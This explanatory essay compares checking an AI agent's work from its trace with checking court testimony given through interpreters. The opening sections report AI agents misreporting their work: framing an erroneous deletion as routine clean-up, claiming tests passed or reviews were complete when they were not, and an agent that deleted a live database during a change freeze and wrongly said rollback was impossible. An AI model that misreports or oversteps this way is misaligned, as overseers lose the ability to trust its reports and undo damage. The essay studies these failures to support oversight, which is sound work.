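# Keeping an auditable source record when overseers see only an AI's account

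## What overseers see and what a source record is

An auditable source record is a stored copy of original words or actions that lets another person check an account of them. AI oversight needs such records because the people who approve or investigate an AI system's work often act after reading only a summary or analysis of it, usually one written by a model.

Courts have had the same problem for much longer. A judge or juror who does not speak a witness's language has to decide the case on an interpreter's version of the testimony. In U.S. federal courts, that version "is the record of the court", according to *Contract Court Interpreters in The Federal Court*, a guidance card from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

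### Agents and their traces

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is a model that can also act, because it has access to tools such as a command line, a browser or a database connection. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, make the same distinction between a fixed set of network weights and a model that can perform actions in an environment. The software around the model carries out each tool call and returns the result, and the model then produces its next step. A job may take a few steps or many thousands.

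The same software writes a log as it runs, which engineers call a trace, a trajectory or a transcript. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines it in much the same way. In practice, the log can contain little reasoning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found reasoning entries in only 11.5% of 5,851 sessions in which real developers worked with coding agents. The median entry was 40 characters long, and they thought it looked more like a summary than the model's full reasoning.

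Few people read a long trace in full, mostly because of its size. Pilditch and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined one run in which an agent tried to produce a machine-learning paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In ordinary English that would be around ten million words, or some eighty working days of reading. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched helper agents 79 times, and the helpers generated 89% of the text. The software replaced the agent's earlier context with a shorter summary eight times so that the agent could keep working, a process engineers call compaction. An agent's closing account of such a run may therefore rest partly on summaries of its own early steps.

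Length is one obstacle, and another is that the evidence about a single decision is scattered over messages, tool results and files, so a reader has to know what to connect (Sun, Yan and colleagues, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, 2026). In interviews cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, seventeen developers described oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that even readers who look at a list of steps with summaries in between miss small errors with large effects.

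Most people read the agent's closing message, so it helps to distinguish what they read from what it describes. The *source* is what the agent did and wrote while it worked. A *rendering* is any version of the source produced for a reader, such as a summary, translation, paraphrase, or written analysis. A *source record* is a stored copy of the source against which a reader can check a rendering. The closing message is the last entry in the trace, but it is also a rendering because it gives an account of the work. The entries for tool calls differ because, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress, the surrounding software records them and the agent does not compose them.

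A trace is also different from the state of the world the agent acted on. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent's last message is "Your flight has been booked", but the reservation exists only if it is in the airline's database.

### The deleted records

Suppose a manager tells an agent to delete every customer record older than 90 days from a company's database. The agent deletes 1,204 records, including 37 newer ones that the date filter failed to exclude. In its closing message, the agent reports that it "cleaned up stale records". The manager now has to approve the job, and on approval the system will overwrite the previous night's backup.

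The filter failed because the database stores dates as text in mixed formats. Most records put the year first, as in 2026-08-14, but a batch from an older system puts the day first, as in 14/11/2026. The agent's command compared dates character by character, which places anything that begins with "14" before anything that begins with "2026", so it treated a record from three weeks ago as very old.

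From the message alone, the approver can tell that the agent reports having finished and that some records are probably gone. The number could be three or the whole table. The approver can't see which rule the agent used to pick out old records, or whether it checked that rule first. The word "stale" makes the review harder, because the approver has to judge whether the records were in fact stale. Nothing in the message would prompt the approver to ask about date formats.

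The trace is short, perhaps a dozen entries. It contains the manager's instruction, a query that printed the first five records, all with dates written year first, then the agent's reasoning that a plain comparison should work, and then the delete command with its filter written out. The last tool output lists the number and date of every record the command removed. An approver who reads the trace learns the count at once and can see that the agent looked at only five records before it deleted over a thousand. The approver can then sort the list by true date, find the 37, and restore them while the backup still exists.

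That still takes some work. The 37 make up about 3% of a long list, and nothing marks them. There is no error message either, because the database did what the command specified. Someone who skims to the end of the trace will see a successful deletion. But the trace lets anyone with a doubt settle it and show the proof to someone else.

The example is invented, but similar cases have occurred. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) recounts how in July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent then told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. The paper also reports trials in which small, freely downloadable models did database chores with hazards built in. In the main set, agents did damage in 739 trials, and 123 of those ended with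 no report, nearly always because the agent had used up its allotted turns. Of the 616 reports that agents wrote, at least 26 missed or denied the damaging change.

That last figure is a lower bound, because the scoring program accepted any report that contained the name of the thing the agent had changed. "Cleaned up stale records" would have passed if the table's name were "records". The trials did not include larger commercial models, which might do better or worse. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to compare the database before and after the job to learn what needs restoring, rather than rely on the agent's report. In the example, that comparison would reveal the 37 missing records even if nobody opened the trace, but operators would need the trace to learn why they were missing.

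### Three kinds of error in a rendering

U.S. Courts' *Ethics, Professional Conduct, Courtroom Protocol, and Interpreting Skills* requires federal court interpreters to preserve the speaker's level of language "without altering, omitting, or adding anything". The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also tells them not to change the speaker's "style, tone or intention". Errors in accounts of an agent's work fall into three similar kinds: omission, alteration (which here includes additions), and a change of tone or framing.

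*Omission* is leaving out something the reader needed. The agent's actual message is an example, since it mentions no count, filter or recent records. Some omission is unavoidable, because a summary that left nothing out would be as long as the trace. But in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median log held 59 actions and the median report four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven. When they gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action the agent had taken, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a reader can't infer much from a report's completeness about whether the developer will keep the code.

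An omission does more harm when the missing fact is that the work is unfinished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not look at every file, even when seeing a single line of a file counted as looking at it. In 27.5% of those incomplete runs the agent did not mention the gap, and in another 52.8% it claimed a complete review. Agents that made this false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

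A false claim of that sort is an *alteration*, meaning that the account contains something the source contradicts or does not support. In the example, the account might read "Deleted 1,204 records older than 90 days", which is more informative than the original message but wrong. An approver who asks for figures could easily get this reply, since nothing in the run had flagged the 37. Adding "after checking the date formats" would also be an alteration, because the check never took place.

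Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports with records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Many of these claims appeared alongside real work. One agent added four to-do files to six that already existed and reported a total of fourteen. Another ran a code checker, filtered out everything except a line with the number of files checked, and reported "All clean"; a later check found a formatting error. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the claim "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had only searched the text of the test files, not run them. A user in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that one of 15 files had not changed, although the agent had reported that it had.

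A change of *tone or framing* is harder to identify, because each stated fact is true. For example, an account might read, "Routine clean-up finished. Removed 1,204 records, including 37 recent ones from an import with non-standard dates." The words "routine" and "non-standard" make the loss of current customer records sound like a quirk of the import, and a busy approver might well sign. The same facts under the heading "37 current records deleted by mistake" would probably lead to a different decision.

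Framing is hard to separate from omission. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) defines framing as selective emphasis and omission together. A workable test is to call the error an omission if adding a fact would correct the account, and framing if the facts are all there but the wording still misleads.

The evidence on framing is also the weakest of the three. Pastorino and Moosavi tested 27 models on news stories and found that their summaries often showed more framing than people's summaries. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), four models summarised interviews and product reviews. Most changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%. These are older models working on ordinary prose, and agents' reports on their own work could be better or worse.

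### What makes a source record auditable

To catch any of these errors, a reviewer has to trace a doubtful rendering back to the source and show others what is there. This requires a source record that is complete, kept, linked to the rendering, protected from alteration and open to the reviewer. If the record in the example lacked any one of these five properties, the reviewer could not reach the 37 records.

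A record can easily become incomplete by accident. If the logging software cuts off long outputs after twenty lines, the approver can still read the filter and the figure of 1,204, and might grow suspicious, but the recent dates appeared only in the list of deleted records, which was cut short. Tidying a record does similar damage. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that, in the traces developers use to train models, clean records of successful runs often lack the failed actions and retries. A reviewer looking for a mistake would want to check those first.

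Mistakes can also surface late. If the system discards traces after 30 days and a customer asks on day 45 where their account went, the old backup is gone too, and only a message about stale records remains. How long a record must be kept depends on how long someone might have reason to dispute what the AI reported.

A link ties the rendering to the run it describes, preferably to the exact step. Without one, an approver checking the message may find forty traces from the same night, several of them clean-ups, and open the wrong one, in which the filter worked. Yang and colleagues describe a real mix-up like this, in which an agent submitted a software fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version without the fix. Transect, a tool that Pilditch and colleagues built for reading long traces, links each label to the step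 it came from so that a reviewer can check it.

The log needs protection because the agent, or a person who answers for its work, may be able to change it. Someone could trim the list of 1,204 deletions to the 1,167 that really were old, and a later reviewer would have no way of knowing. A log can also be lost without bad faith. In two 2026 incidents that Kaya and colleagues recount, agents deleted a company's live database together with backups of it, which were automated snapshots in one case and copies on the same storage volume in the other. A log on that volume would have been deleted too. In both cases, the data was recovered only from copies that the hosting providers held where the agents could not reach them.

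A record with all of these properties is still useless to an approver who cannot read it. A vendor running the agent may hold a perfect trace but show customers only the closing message. An approver who asks whether anything went wrong will then get another account instead of the trace. Even an approver who can open the file may be unable to use it if it holds thousands of machine-formatted entries, with no way to search them or sort the deletions by date.

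## How courts record testimony given through an interpreter

In U.S. federal courts, a reporter under oath takes down every word, certifies the notes and files them with the court's clerk, and any member of the public may read them. But when a witness testifies in Spanish or Somali, the reporter takes down the interpreter's English rendering, and the witness's own words are normally lost once the hearing is over.

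### From the question to the court transcript

A lawyer asks a question in English. The interpreter repeats it in the witness's language, the witness answers in that language, and the interpreter gives the answer in English. The court reporter types the lawyer's question and the interpreter's answer. The New York State-Federal Judicial Council's *Interpreters in Federal and New York State Courts* advises lawyers to have witnesses wait for the full translation, even if the witnesses understood the English. A lawyer who understands the witness's reply also has to wait for the interpreter, because the judge and jury "need to hear it from the interpreter".

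Interpreters call this turn-taking the consecutive mode. Section 1827 of the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* makes it the default for witnesses, while a defendant who is following the trial gets a running interpretation. In each exchange with a witness, the interpreter translates the question and then the answer. According to Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants*, a handbook for lawyers, the court transcript contains only the English questions and answers, so it omits the translated question and the witness's original answer.

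Readers can easily overlook that the record omits the question as the interpreter translated it. EIN's *Interpretation at the hearing*, a guide for lawyers in British asylum appeals, gives an example in which a government lawyer asks whether the police ever charged the applicant with an offence. The applicant's country has no equivalent of a police charge, so the interpreter asks instead whether the applicant ever went before a court. The applicant says no, and the record reads, "No, I was never charged with any offence." The recorded answer fits the lawyer's question. If the applicant later describes a formal accusation by the police, a reader of the record will probably suspect a lie.

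People in the room can sometimes catch a mistake as it happens. The New York State-Federal Judicial Council recommends that lawyers raise a challenge immediately, out of the jury's hearing, and places the burden of proof on the challenger. Interpreters who notice their own errors should tell the judge, even after the proceeding has ended. These safeguards depend on someone present knowing both languages and listening for mistakes, which many lawyers can't do for their own clients.

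### What federal law requires

The basic rule on court records is section 753(b) of the same title (U.S. Code, *§ 753. Reporters*). It requires a verbatim record of all criminal proceedings in open court, and of other proceedings in open court unless the parties agree otherwise with the judge's approval. Courts may make the record by "shorthand, mechanical means, electronic sound recording, or any other method", subject to the judge's approval and to regulations from the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body.

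The reporter has to certify the original notes or recording and promptly file them with the clerk, who must preserve them for at least ten years. Anyone may inspect them without charge during office hours. A party who agrees to pay the fee can have any part transcribed. Courts presume that a certified transcript is correct until someone shows otherwise.

Such a record is kept, protected and open to reviewers. But section 753 has no separate provision for testimony in other languages, so whether the record includes the witness's own words depends on how the reporter makes it. A stenographer who doesn't know Tagalog cannot take it down. A sound recording would capture both the Tagalog and the English, since the witness and interpreter take turns speaking in the consecutive mode. The clerk would then have to keep the witness's own words for ten years as part of the original record.

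Recordings have gaps too. In the trial that led to the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Commonwealth vs. Daniel R. Figueroa* (2026), the courtroom recording was inaudible whenever the lawyers conferred at the judge's bench, so nobody could transcribe those conversations.

Congress added a rule specifically for interpreted proceedings in 1988. Under section 1827(d)(2), in proceedings that the United States institutes, any party may ask for a sound recording, and the judge "shall determine whether to require" one. The U.S. Code tells the judge to consider, "among other things":

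- the interpreter's qualifications and previous experience of interpreting in court;
- whether the language is one for which there are no federally certified interpreters;
- the complexity or length of the proceeding.

The judge has to rule on the request but may refuse it. The second factor should help in most languages, since the federal certification exam is currently available only for Spanish, according to the New York State-Federal Judicial Council. Timing is a harder problem, because a party has to ask for the recording before anyone knows whether the interpreter will make a mistake.

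The rule is stricter for grand juries, which meet in private to decide whether to bring charges. If the accused asks, the presiding officer must order a sound recording of the interpreted part, without weighing any factors. But when a U.S. attorney's office runs the grand jury, section 1827(i) makes a U.S. attorney the presiding officer, so the prosecution must order the recording. Also, a person who doesn't know that a grand jury is hearing witnesses can't ask for a recording.

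Section 1827 does not specify how long these recordings must be kept or who may listen to them. Among handbooks for defence lawyers, Norton Tooby's advises counsel to try to tape the interpretation so that a second interpreter can later compare the two versions. The Gillis Long Desk Manual's *Challenging Interpreter Competence* recommends having a second interpreter in the courtroom and suggests an audio recording as the fallback, but warns that it is unclear whether a court would allow one.

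### Why the English version is also the evidence

U.S. courts instruct jurors who speak the witness's language to ignore the witness's original words and rely on the interpreter's English, even though these jurors might be a useful check on the interpreter.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hernandez v. New York* (1991) arose from a trial over a Brooklyn shooting in which the main witnesses were going to testify in Spanish. The prosecutor struck two bilingual people from the jury pool. He explained that when he asked whether they could accept the interpreter's version, they had looked away and said hesitantly that they would try. The defendant, Dionisio Hernandez, argued that this was ethnic discrimination, because any honest bilingual person would hesitate before promising to disregard words they could understand.

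The Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. The dispute was about discrimination, and the justices assumed that jurors must accept the official translation. Justice Kennedy, writing for four of them, reasoned that a judge may dismiss a juror who cannot accept that translation, so the prosecutor's worry was a legitimate reason unrelated to race. Kennedy called it a "harsh paradox" that people could learn enough English to serve on a jury and then lose their place because they knew a second language. He suggested letting Spanish-speaking jurors raise concerns about the translation discreetly with the judge.

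A footnote in the opinion describes an earlier trial without such an arrangement. A juror named Dorothy Kim asked the judge about a word that the court transcript spells "La Vado". The interpreter had translated it as "bar", but Kim understood it to mean a restroom, where she thought someone working undercover was more likely to meet. The interpreter objected that jurors should listen to the English and not the Spanish. According to the transcript, Kim answered, "You're an idiot." She later explained that she had said "it's an idiom", but the judge dismissed her from the jury.

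Kim may have been wrong about the restroom, because the witness said under further questioning that none of the conversations had happened there. But the Spanish word is in the record only because a juror repeated it aloud, and the reporter seems to have spelled it by ear. The argument over "idiot" and "idiom" concerned English words the reporter heard directly. A clear sound recording might have settled both points.

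Massachusetts courts still instruct jurors that they must rely on the English interpretation "even if you think the interpreter has made a mistake" (*Use of an Interpreter*, standard jury instruction, 2019).

Courts do this because a juror who translates privately is in effect a witness whom no lawyer can question, and the other jurors would have to take that person's word for what the testimony meant. With a single English version, all the jurors decide on the same evidence and the lawyers can contest it. The drawback is that a juror who is well placed to notice an error in the interpretation has to ignore it.

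Courts apply this principle even to recorded interviews. When police tape an interview in English, the jury can listen to the tape, and the judge should tell jurors that they may disregard a transcript wherever it differs from what they hear. When the interview is in Spanish, the English transcript is the only evidence of what the words meant, under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Portillo* (2012). The tape is generally not admitted unless something else on it matters, such as a tone of voice that bears on whether a confession was voluntary. If the two sides disagree about the translation, each may present its own through an expert, and the jury chooses between them.

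### The language conduit rule

Many interpreted conversations take place before trial, at a police station or an airport. The officer who asked the questions heard only the interpreter's English, but the prosecution may still want that officer to tell the jury what the defendant said.

Hearsay rules generally prevent a witness from repeating someone else's out-of-court statement to prove that it is true, although a defendant's own statements are exempt. The Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to cross-examine the people whose testimony the prosecution uses against them. Under the language conduit rule, courts treat the interpreter's English as the defendant's own words, so the hearsay exemption applies. The interpreter does not have to appear either because, as Ross (2014) puts the courts' reasoning in *A Defendant's Right to Confront His Translated Statements*,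 a defendant has no right to "confront himself".

In 1892 a Massachusetts court held that people who agree to talk through an interpreter adopt the interpreter's words as their own, as the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Glenis A. AdonSoto* (2016) recounts. Federal courts developed the conduit rule for hearsay and later extended it to the Confrontation Clause, according to Xu's *Confrontation and the Law of Evidence* (2014).

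The rule does not cover every interpreter. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Servillana Soriano* (2024), a short, nonprecedential ruling, shows how judges apply it. They consider who supplied the interpreter, whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead or distort, the interpreter's qualifications and skill, and whether people's later actions were consistent with the translated statements. Soriano was appealing a conviction for conspiracy to defraud the government in connection with work visas, and the evidence included a written statement from an interview conducted through translators.

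The government had supplied the translators, which counted in Soriano's favour, but she could not point to any evidence of bias. On the translators' skill, the Ninth Circuit relied on a test the officers ran during the interview. They had the translators read her statements back to her line by line and inserted deliberate errors, and she found and corrected every one. The fourth factor was irrelevant because she took no action after signing.

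A read-back with planted errors takes little effort, and it shows that the speaker is paying attention and that the translators can carry a correction back. It is less effective at catching a misunderstanding, because it goes through the same translators. The Massachusetts Association of Court Interpreters (2016) cites the case of a man with a Cuban dialect who, when asked for a loan, exclaimed, "¡Hombre, ni tengo diez kilos!" He meant that he didn't have ten cents. A court interpreter rendered it as "Man, I don't even have ten kilos", and the man was convicted on drug charges. If someone had read the English sentence back to him in Spanish, he would probably have heard "diez kilos" again and confirmed it.

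The association used the example in a brief that asked the Supreme Court to reject the conduit rule. It argued that an interpreter has to use judgment to understand what the speaker means, choose how to express it in the other language, and deliver it in a matching tone, all within seconds. A Spanish speaker with no money may say, literally, that he has nowhere to fall down dead. "I didn't even have a dime to my name" is a fair translation, but it loses the desperation. On this view, the English words are the interpreter's, so the defence should be able to question the interpreter about them.

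The Eleventh Circuit had accepted that argument in 2013, in the case of a traveller from Haiti whom a border officer questioned through a Creole interpreter at Miami airport. Other federal appeals courts disagree, and the Ninth Circuit was still applying the conduit rule in 2024. In 2016 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court called the question a "thicket" on which the U.S. Supreme Court had yet to give guidance.

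Cross-examination would help expose an interpreter's bias or lack of training. It would do less to establish what the defendant said, since an interpreter who handles many calls is unlikely to remember one sentence from two years earlier. *Who Is the Declarant of the English Translation* (Ito, 2016) examines a recorded Toronto police interview conducted through a Dari interpreter. Ito rated the interpreting of its 1,283 utterances at about 95% accurate. People who know only one of the languages can pick up clues from pauses and turn-taking, but Ito concluded that a complete second translation was indispensable. Ito would still let courts treat the interpreter as a conduit for the defendant's words, but only if the prosecution provided video of the interview and a certified interpreter who had checked the translation and could testify about it.

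### Proceedings that keep the original speech

Some institutions give the original words priority over the interpretation. CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, publishes a notice that interpretation is meant to help communication and is not an authentic or verbatim record. It ends, "Only the original speech is authentic." Diplomats therefore know that the interpreter's version doesn't bind the speaker. A jury could hardly work this way, because it has to reach a verdict and most of its members cannot understand the original words. The notice also sets no period for keeping the original speech and gives nobody a right to hear it again.

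In a 2003 case that EIN quotes, the High Court observed that officials in British asylum interviews wrote down the questions and replies only in English translation. It added that applicants without their own interpreter were at a disadvantage in finding errors, and that officials and tribunals often judged credibility by consistency. This can harm truthful applicants, who may look inconsistent because two interpreters translated the same word differently. For appeal hearings, EIN advises lawyers to bring their own interpreter, who sits beside them, listens to the official one and notes any problems.

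Massachusetts changed its practice after a case involving an interpreted call that nobody recorded. In July 2012, police in Stoughton arrested Glenis AdonSoto, a Spanish speaker, on suspicion of drunk driving. At the station, an officer called a telephone interpreter on speakerphone. The interpreter relayed her rights and the instructions for a breath test, which she failed to complete in three attempts. At trial, the officer testified to what AdonSoto had said, although he had understood only the interpreter's English.

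The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the conviction. It found that the interpreter had acted as AdonSoto's agent and that AdonSoto had not identified any mistranslation. But the judges responded to her complaint that an interpreter's reliability could not be assessed. They wrote that they expected police from then on to record all interviews and interrogations that use interpreter services, "where practicable". Officers must tell the suspect about the recording.

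The judges thought recording would be a small burden, because police already record interviews at station houses and an officer would only have to make the call in a room with the equipment and switch it on. They also noted that telephone interpreters may live in another state or country and may not be available to testify, which makes the recording more valuable. However, they did not bar unrecorded statements from trial, and the opinion does not set a retention period. The defence's access to recordings is better protected, because the state's rules of criminal procedure already require prosecutors to let the defence copy any recorded statement by the defendant.

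### Arguments against keeping everything

The usual objection to a bilingual record is cost. In a 1994 decision that Norton Tooby quotes, a Colorado appeals court wrote that any means of making one would be "cumbersome and expensive". Appeals courts in Arizona and Idaho also declined to require transcripts of the original testimony. The Massachusetts Association of Court Interpreters reports that federal district courts used interpreters in 287,579 court events in fiscal year 2014.

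Most of the expense, however, comes from translating and typing. In Portillo, prosecutors estimated that an English transcript of one police interview would cost $2,120. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court agreed that they did not have to translate every recording, and it let judges demand a transcript only of statements that prosecutors planned to use. But it was not persuaded that leaving translation to the defence would save money, because a competent defence lawyer would have to get one, and taxpayers would usually pay for that too, since most defendants are poor. A court can keep an audio recording of every interpreted hearing and pay for translation only when someone disputes a passage.

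Delay is a more serious worry. Ito's check of the Toronto interview involved a 22-hour session with a second interpreter, and no trial could stop for that at each doubtful word. For a police interview, lawyers can avoid the delay by exchanging transcripts early and settling their differences before the jury arrives. They can't do this with live testimony, but recording it takes up no trial time, and the parties can leave a close comparison until there is a reason for one.

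A court can store the tape without playing it to the jury. This would also address two reasonable concerns that appear in Portillo about giving the tape equal standing with the English transcript. Jurors who knew the language might retranslate the testimony for themselves, and other jurors might read too much into a tone of voice they couldn't judge. The jury can base its decision on the English transcript while lawyers and expert translators use the original to contest the translation.

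How interpreters react to being checked is uncertain. Norton Tooby expects that a visible tape recorder would make them more careful. EIN describes an asylum hearing at which the applicant's own interpreter criticized the official interpreter, who then lowered her voice so that others could not hear her interpretation. A microphone close to her would have made it harder to avoid being heard.

A recording can also go unused. In the Figueroa case, a detective interviewed Daniel Figueroa in Spanish about a fight with two brothers in a park. The police recorded the whole interview and gave the defence a copy, but the prosecution never had it translated. At trial, Figueroa testified that the brothers had carried knives and that he had defended himself with a tree branch. The detective, whose English report had summarised what seemed important at the time, then told the jury that Figueroa had mentioned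 neither the knives nor the branch in the interview. It is hard to test a claim that someone left something out without the whole conversation, which the recording contained. The Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld the conviction in August 2026. It wrote that translating such interviews would be prudent, but Figueroa had never shown that the detective's account was wrong, and he had not asked for time to get a translation.

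## Appeals over interpreter errors

Daniel Figueroa lost his appeal partly because he never showed that the detective's account of his interview was wrong. People who appeal over an interpreter's mistakes in court usually have to prove a specific error too. They must also have objected at the time and must show prejudice, which means harm serious enough to matter to the outcome.

Someone who did not object to an interpreter's error at trial has usually forfeited the right to have it reviewed in the ordinary way on appeal. Judges can still correct a "plain error", but *Errors in Interpretation* (Hovland, 1993) explains that they reserve this for serious cases, such as an unfair trial, and that some courts also require the error to be obvious from the trial record. Similarly, in immigration law, a person fighting deportation must first raise the problem with the Board of Immigration Appeals,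 which reviews immigration judges' decisions.

The second requirement is proof. A party who learns of a mistranslation only after the trial must identify exactly which evidence the interpreter got wrong and support the claim with an affidavit or other proof, according to a 1914 state ruling quoted in the New Mexico Court of Appeals' *State v. W Sanchez* (2009).

Tests for prejudice vary. In deportation cases, the Ninth Circuit asks whether "a better translation would have made a difference" to the outcome, a standard it calls "onerous, but not insurmountable". *Speak Anglish* (Benton, 2020) describes a stricter test from 2006, in which the Board of Immigration Appeals required a fact or legal argument that the interpreter had failed to convey and that would have compelled a different result.

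An English-only record makes interpreter errors hard to challenge at every stage. A defendant who needs an interpreter usually can't tell that the English is wrong, and neither can a lawyer who speaks only English, so nobody objects. Without the original words, nobody can later compare the two versions and find the error. Judges then have to decide, without knowing the correct translation, whether it would have changed the result.

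Few of these appeals succeed. The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson reviewed them for her book *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990) and, according to Hovland, found that judges generally reject them, mainly because the appellant has no concrete evidence of bad interpreting. In *Interpreting the Court Interpreters Act* (2014), Miller counted more than 90 cases under the federal interpreter statute since 1978 and called reversals "exceedingly rare". Those cases include disputes over whether a defendant needed an interpreter at all.

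### Errors that show in the English

Sometimes the English transcript alone can reveal interpreting errors. In *Perez-Lastor v. INS*, a deportation case from 2000, the Ninth Circuit listed three kinds of evidence: incorrectly translated words, answers that do not fit the questions, and statements by the witness that they are having trouble understanding. The court found that poor translation had denied Perez-Lastor a fair hearing.

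The Ninth Circuit applied that list in detail in *Aymo v. Sessions* (2018). Riad Aymo, an Oromo from Ethiopia, had asked for asylum. The immigration judge did not believe him, and the Board agreed. One reason was that his testimony conflicted with the notes of an interview at the border. According to the notes, Aymo said that he had "escaped" from detention. At the hearing he said that the authorities had released him, and insisted that he had never claimed to have escaped.

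The hearing had its own interpreter, who translated one of Aymo's answers about his guards as "they were escaping, you know, and then coming back". Guards would have no need to escape from their own camp, and the appeal judges thought that Aymo had probably said they were leaving and that both interpreters had mistranslated the word. Elsewhere, the hearing interpreter translated Aymo as saying that his father "was arrested for two times, for the second time". When a later arrest came up, the immigration judge accused Aymo of changing his testimony from two arrests to three.

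The Ninth Circuit gave little weight to the government's point that Aymo had said he understood the interpreter, because a witness can understand a mistranslated question and cannot check how the interpreter puts the answer into English. Aymo had no lawyer before the Board and had not explicitly claimed a due process violation, but he had urged the Board to read the transcript of his hearing, and the court accepted that as raising the issue. The errors had also clearly prejudiced him, since many of the Board's reasons for disbelieving him came directly from the interpreter's bad English. The court ordered a new hearing with a new interpreter and barred any use of his earlier testimony.

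Other successful appeals rested on problems that an English speaker could notice. Benton recounts a 1984 case in which a man named Augustin was asked whether he was a native of Haiti. The interpreter rendered his answer as "I am not married yet, but I know I am the ..." Hovland describes *People v. Starling*, a 1974 Illinois robbery case in which the interpreter kept having private conversations with the only alleged victim. The defence objected repeatedly, and even the prosecutor remarked that the witness was hard to follow. The appeal court ordered a new trial solely because of the interpreting.

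But visible confusion isn't always enough to win an appeal. Maria Tercero-Bautista, a Guatemalan who speaks the Mayan language Q'anjob'al and cannot read or write, had no lawyer at her hearing. She told the judge that the interpreter's dialect differed from hers. The judge asked one question six times. When she protested, "That's not what I said", the judge replied, "That is what you said." Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges in *Tercero-Bautista v. Blanche* rejected her claim in June 2026 because she had not identified specific misunderstandings or explained how they affected her testimony or the result.

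The third judge, Richard Paez, had also sat on Aymo's case. He thought the errors were obvious from the transcript and would have presumed prejudice, since nobody can know what the woman would have said with an interpreter she understood. The majority's rule avoids repeating hearings that would end the same way, but it requires an illiterate woman to reconstruct, from an English transcript, a conversation she says she couldn't follow.

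A claimant with only a general complaint is even less likely to succeed. In another deportation case, a woman named Mendoza had expressed difficulty with "very few words". She pointed to no misunderstanding that could have affected the decision, so the Ninth Circuit (2004) presumed that there had been none.

### Fluent errors

A reader who sees broken English in a transcript can suspect an interpreting error. But if the interpreter produces a smooth, responsive sentence that the witness never said, the transcript looks normal.

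Hovland opens with a story from a Washington State task force, which did not vouch for the story's accuracy. A farm worker from Mexico claimed compensation for a back injury. He used the word "cintura" for his lower back, and a Salvadoran interpreter translated it as "waist". When the judge asked about this, the worker denied having any injury except to his back. He lost because the judge found him inconsistent and evasive, and someone reading only the English would probably have agreed.

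Evidence from outside the conversation sometimes reveals an interpreting error that reads smoothly. The notes of Aymo's border interview recorded him as saying that the police wanted to kill him because they thought he had a "master plan" to turn young people against the government. At the hearing he explained that the master plan was the government's own plan for developing the capital, and that young Oromo people had protested against it. The reports and declarations he had filed covered those protests, and without them the interview notes would have looked like a plain admission.

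A second interpreter can also expose an error. Benton describes a 1930 deportation case in which Helen Gonzales twice denied being a prostitute and then, according to the interpreter, admitted it. At a later hearing she said she did not understand him. Through another interpreter, she explained that she had never worked as a prostitute and had misunderstood the first interpreter's translation of the word. He was a Frenchman who had learned to "speak Mexican" in Egypt, from Mexicans and others he occasionally met there. The appeal court found him incompetent.

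The best evidence of how much an English transcript can hide comes from two Minnesota rape trials of Hmong men around 1990. Tapes of both survived. Ruth Hammond, a journalist who had studied Hmong, retranslated testimony for a local newspaper and had native speakers check parts of it. Hovland reports that in the trial of New Chue Her, the interpreter had changed nearly a third of the exchanges between lawyers and Hmong witnesses. The accuser in that trial testified that her attackers had pointed a knife and a gun at her, neither of which she had mentioned before the trial, but the jury heard "I was in dangerous due to the force and I have to do."

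That sentence is visibly garbled, but another error in the same trial left no sign. Under cross-examination, the woman gave a second explanation of how she had hurt herself, and the interpreter left it out. The Minnesota Court of Appeals later cited her bruises as support for her account, with no way of knowing about the second explanation.

In the trial of King Buachee Lee, reviewers listened to eight hours of tape and found several hundred errors. Interpreters had left out between a third and a half of the witnesses' responses. They had also changed the tone of what remained, turning "maybe" into "in fact" and "said" into "threatened" or "retorted". These changes make a witness sound more certain or a defendant more menacing, and none would look odd in a transcript.

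In her study of court interpreting, Berk-Seligson found that interpreters' English versions of Spanish answers were in most cases longer on average than the answers themselves, although she would have expected them to be much shorter. The extra length doesn't prove that the meaning changed, but the additional words came from the interpreter.

It is harder to establish how much such changes sway a jury. The foreman in Her's trial read the corrected testimony and said he couldn't be sure that the jury would have convicted on it. He was only one juror looking back, and a judge who considered parts of the same retranslation reached the opposite view. The judge refused Her a new trial in 1993 on the ground that the errors had helped the defendant by making the testimony less detailed and less graphic.

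### When nobody made a record of the problem

The two appeals that follow failed even though everyone in the courtroom knew that the interpreting was in trouble.

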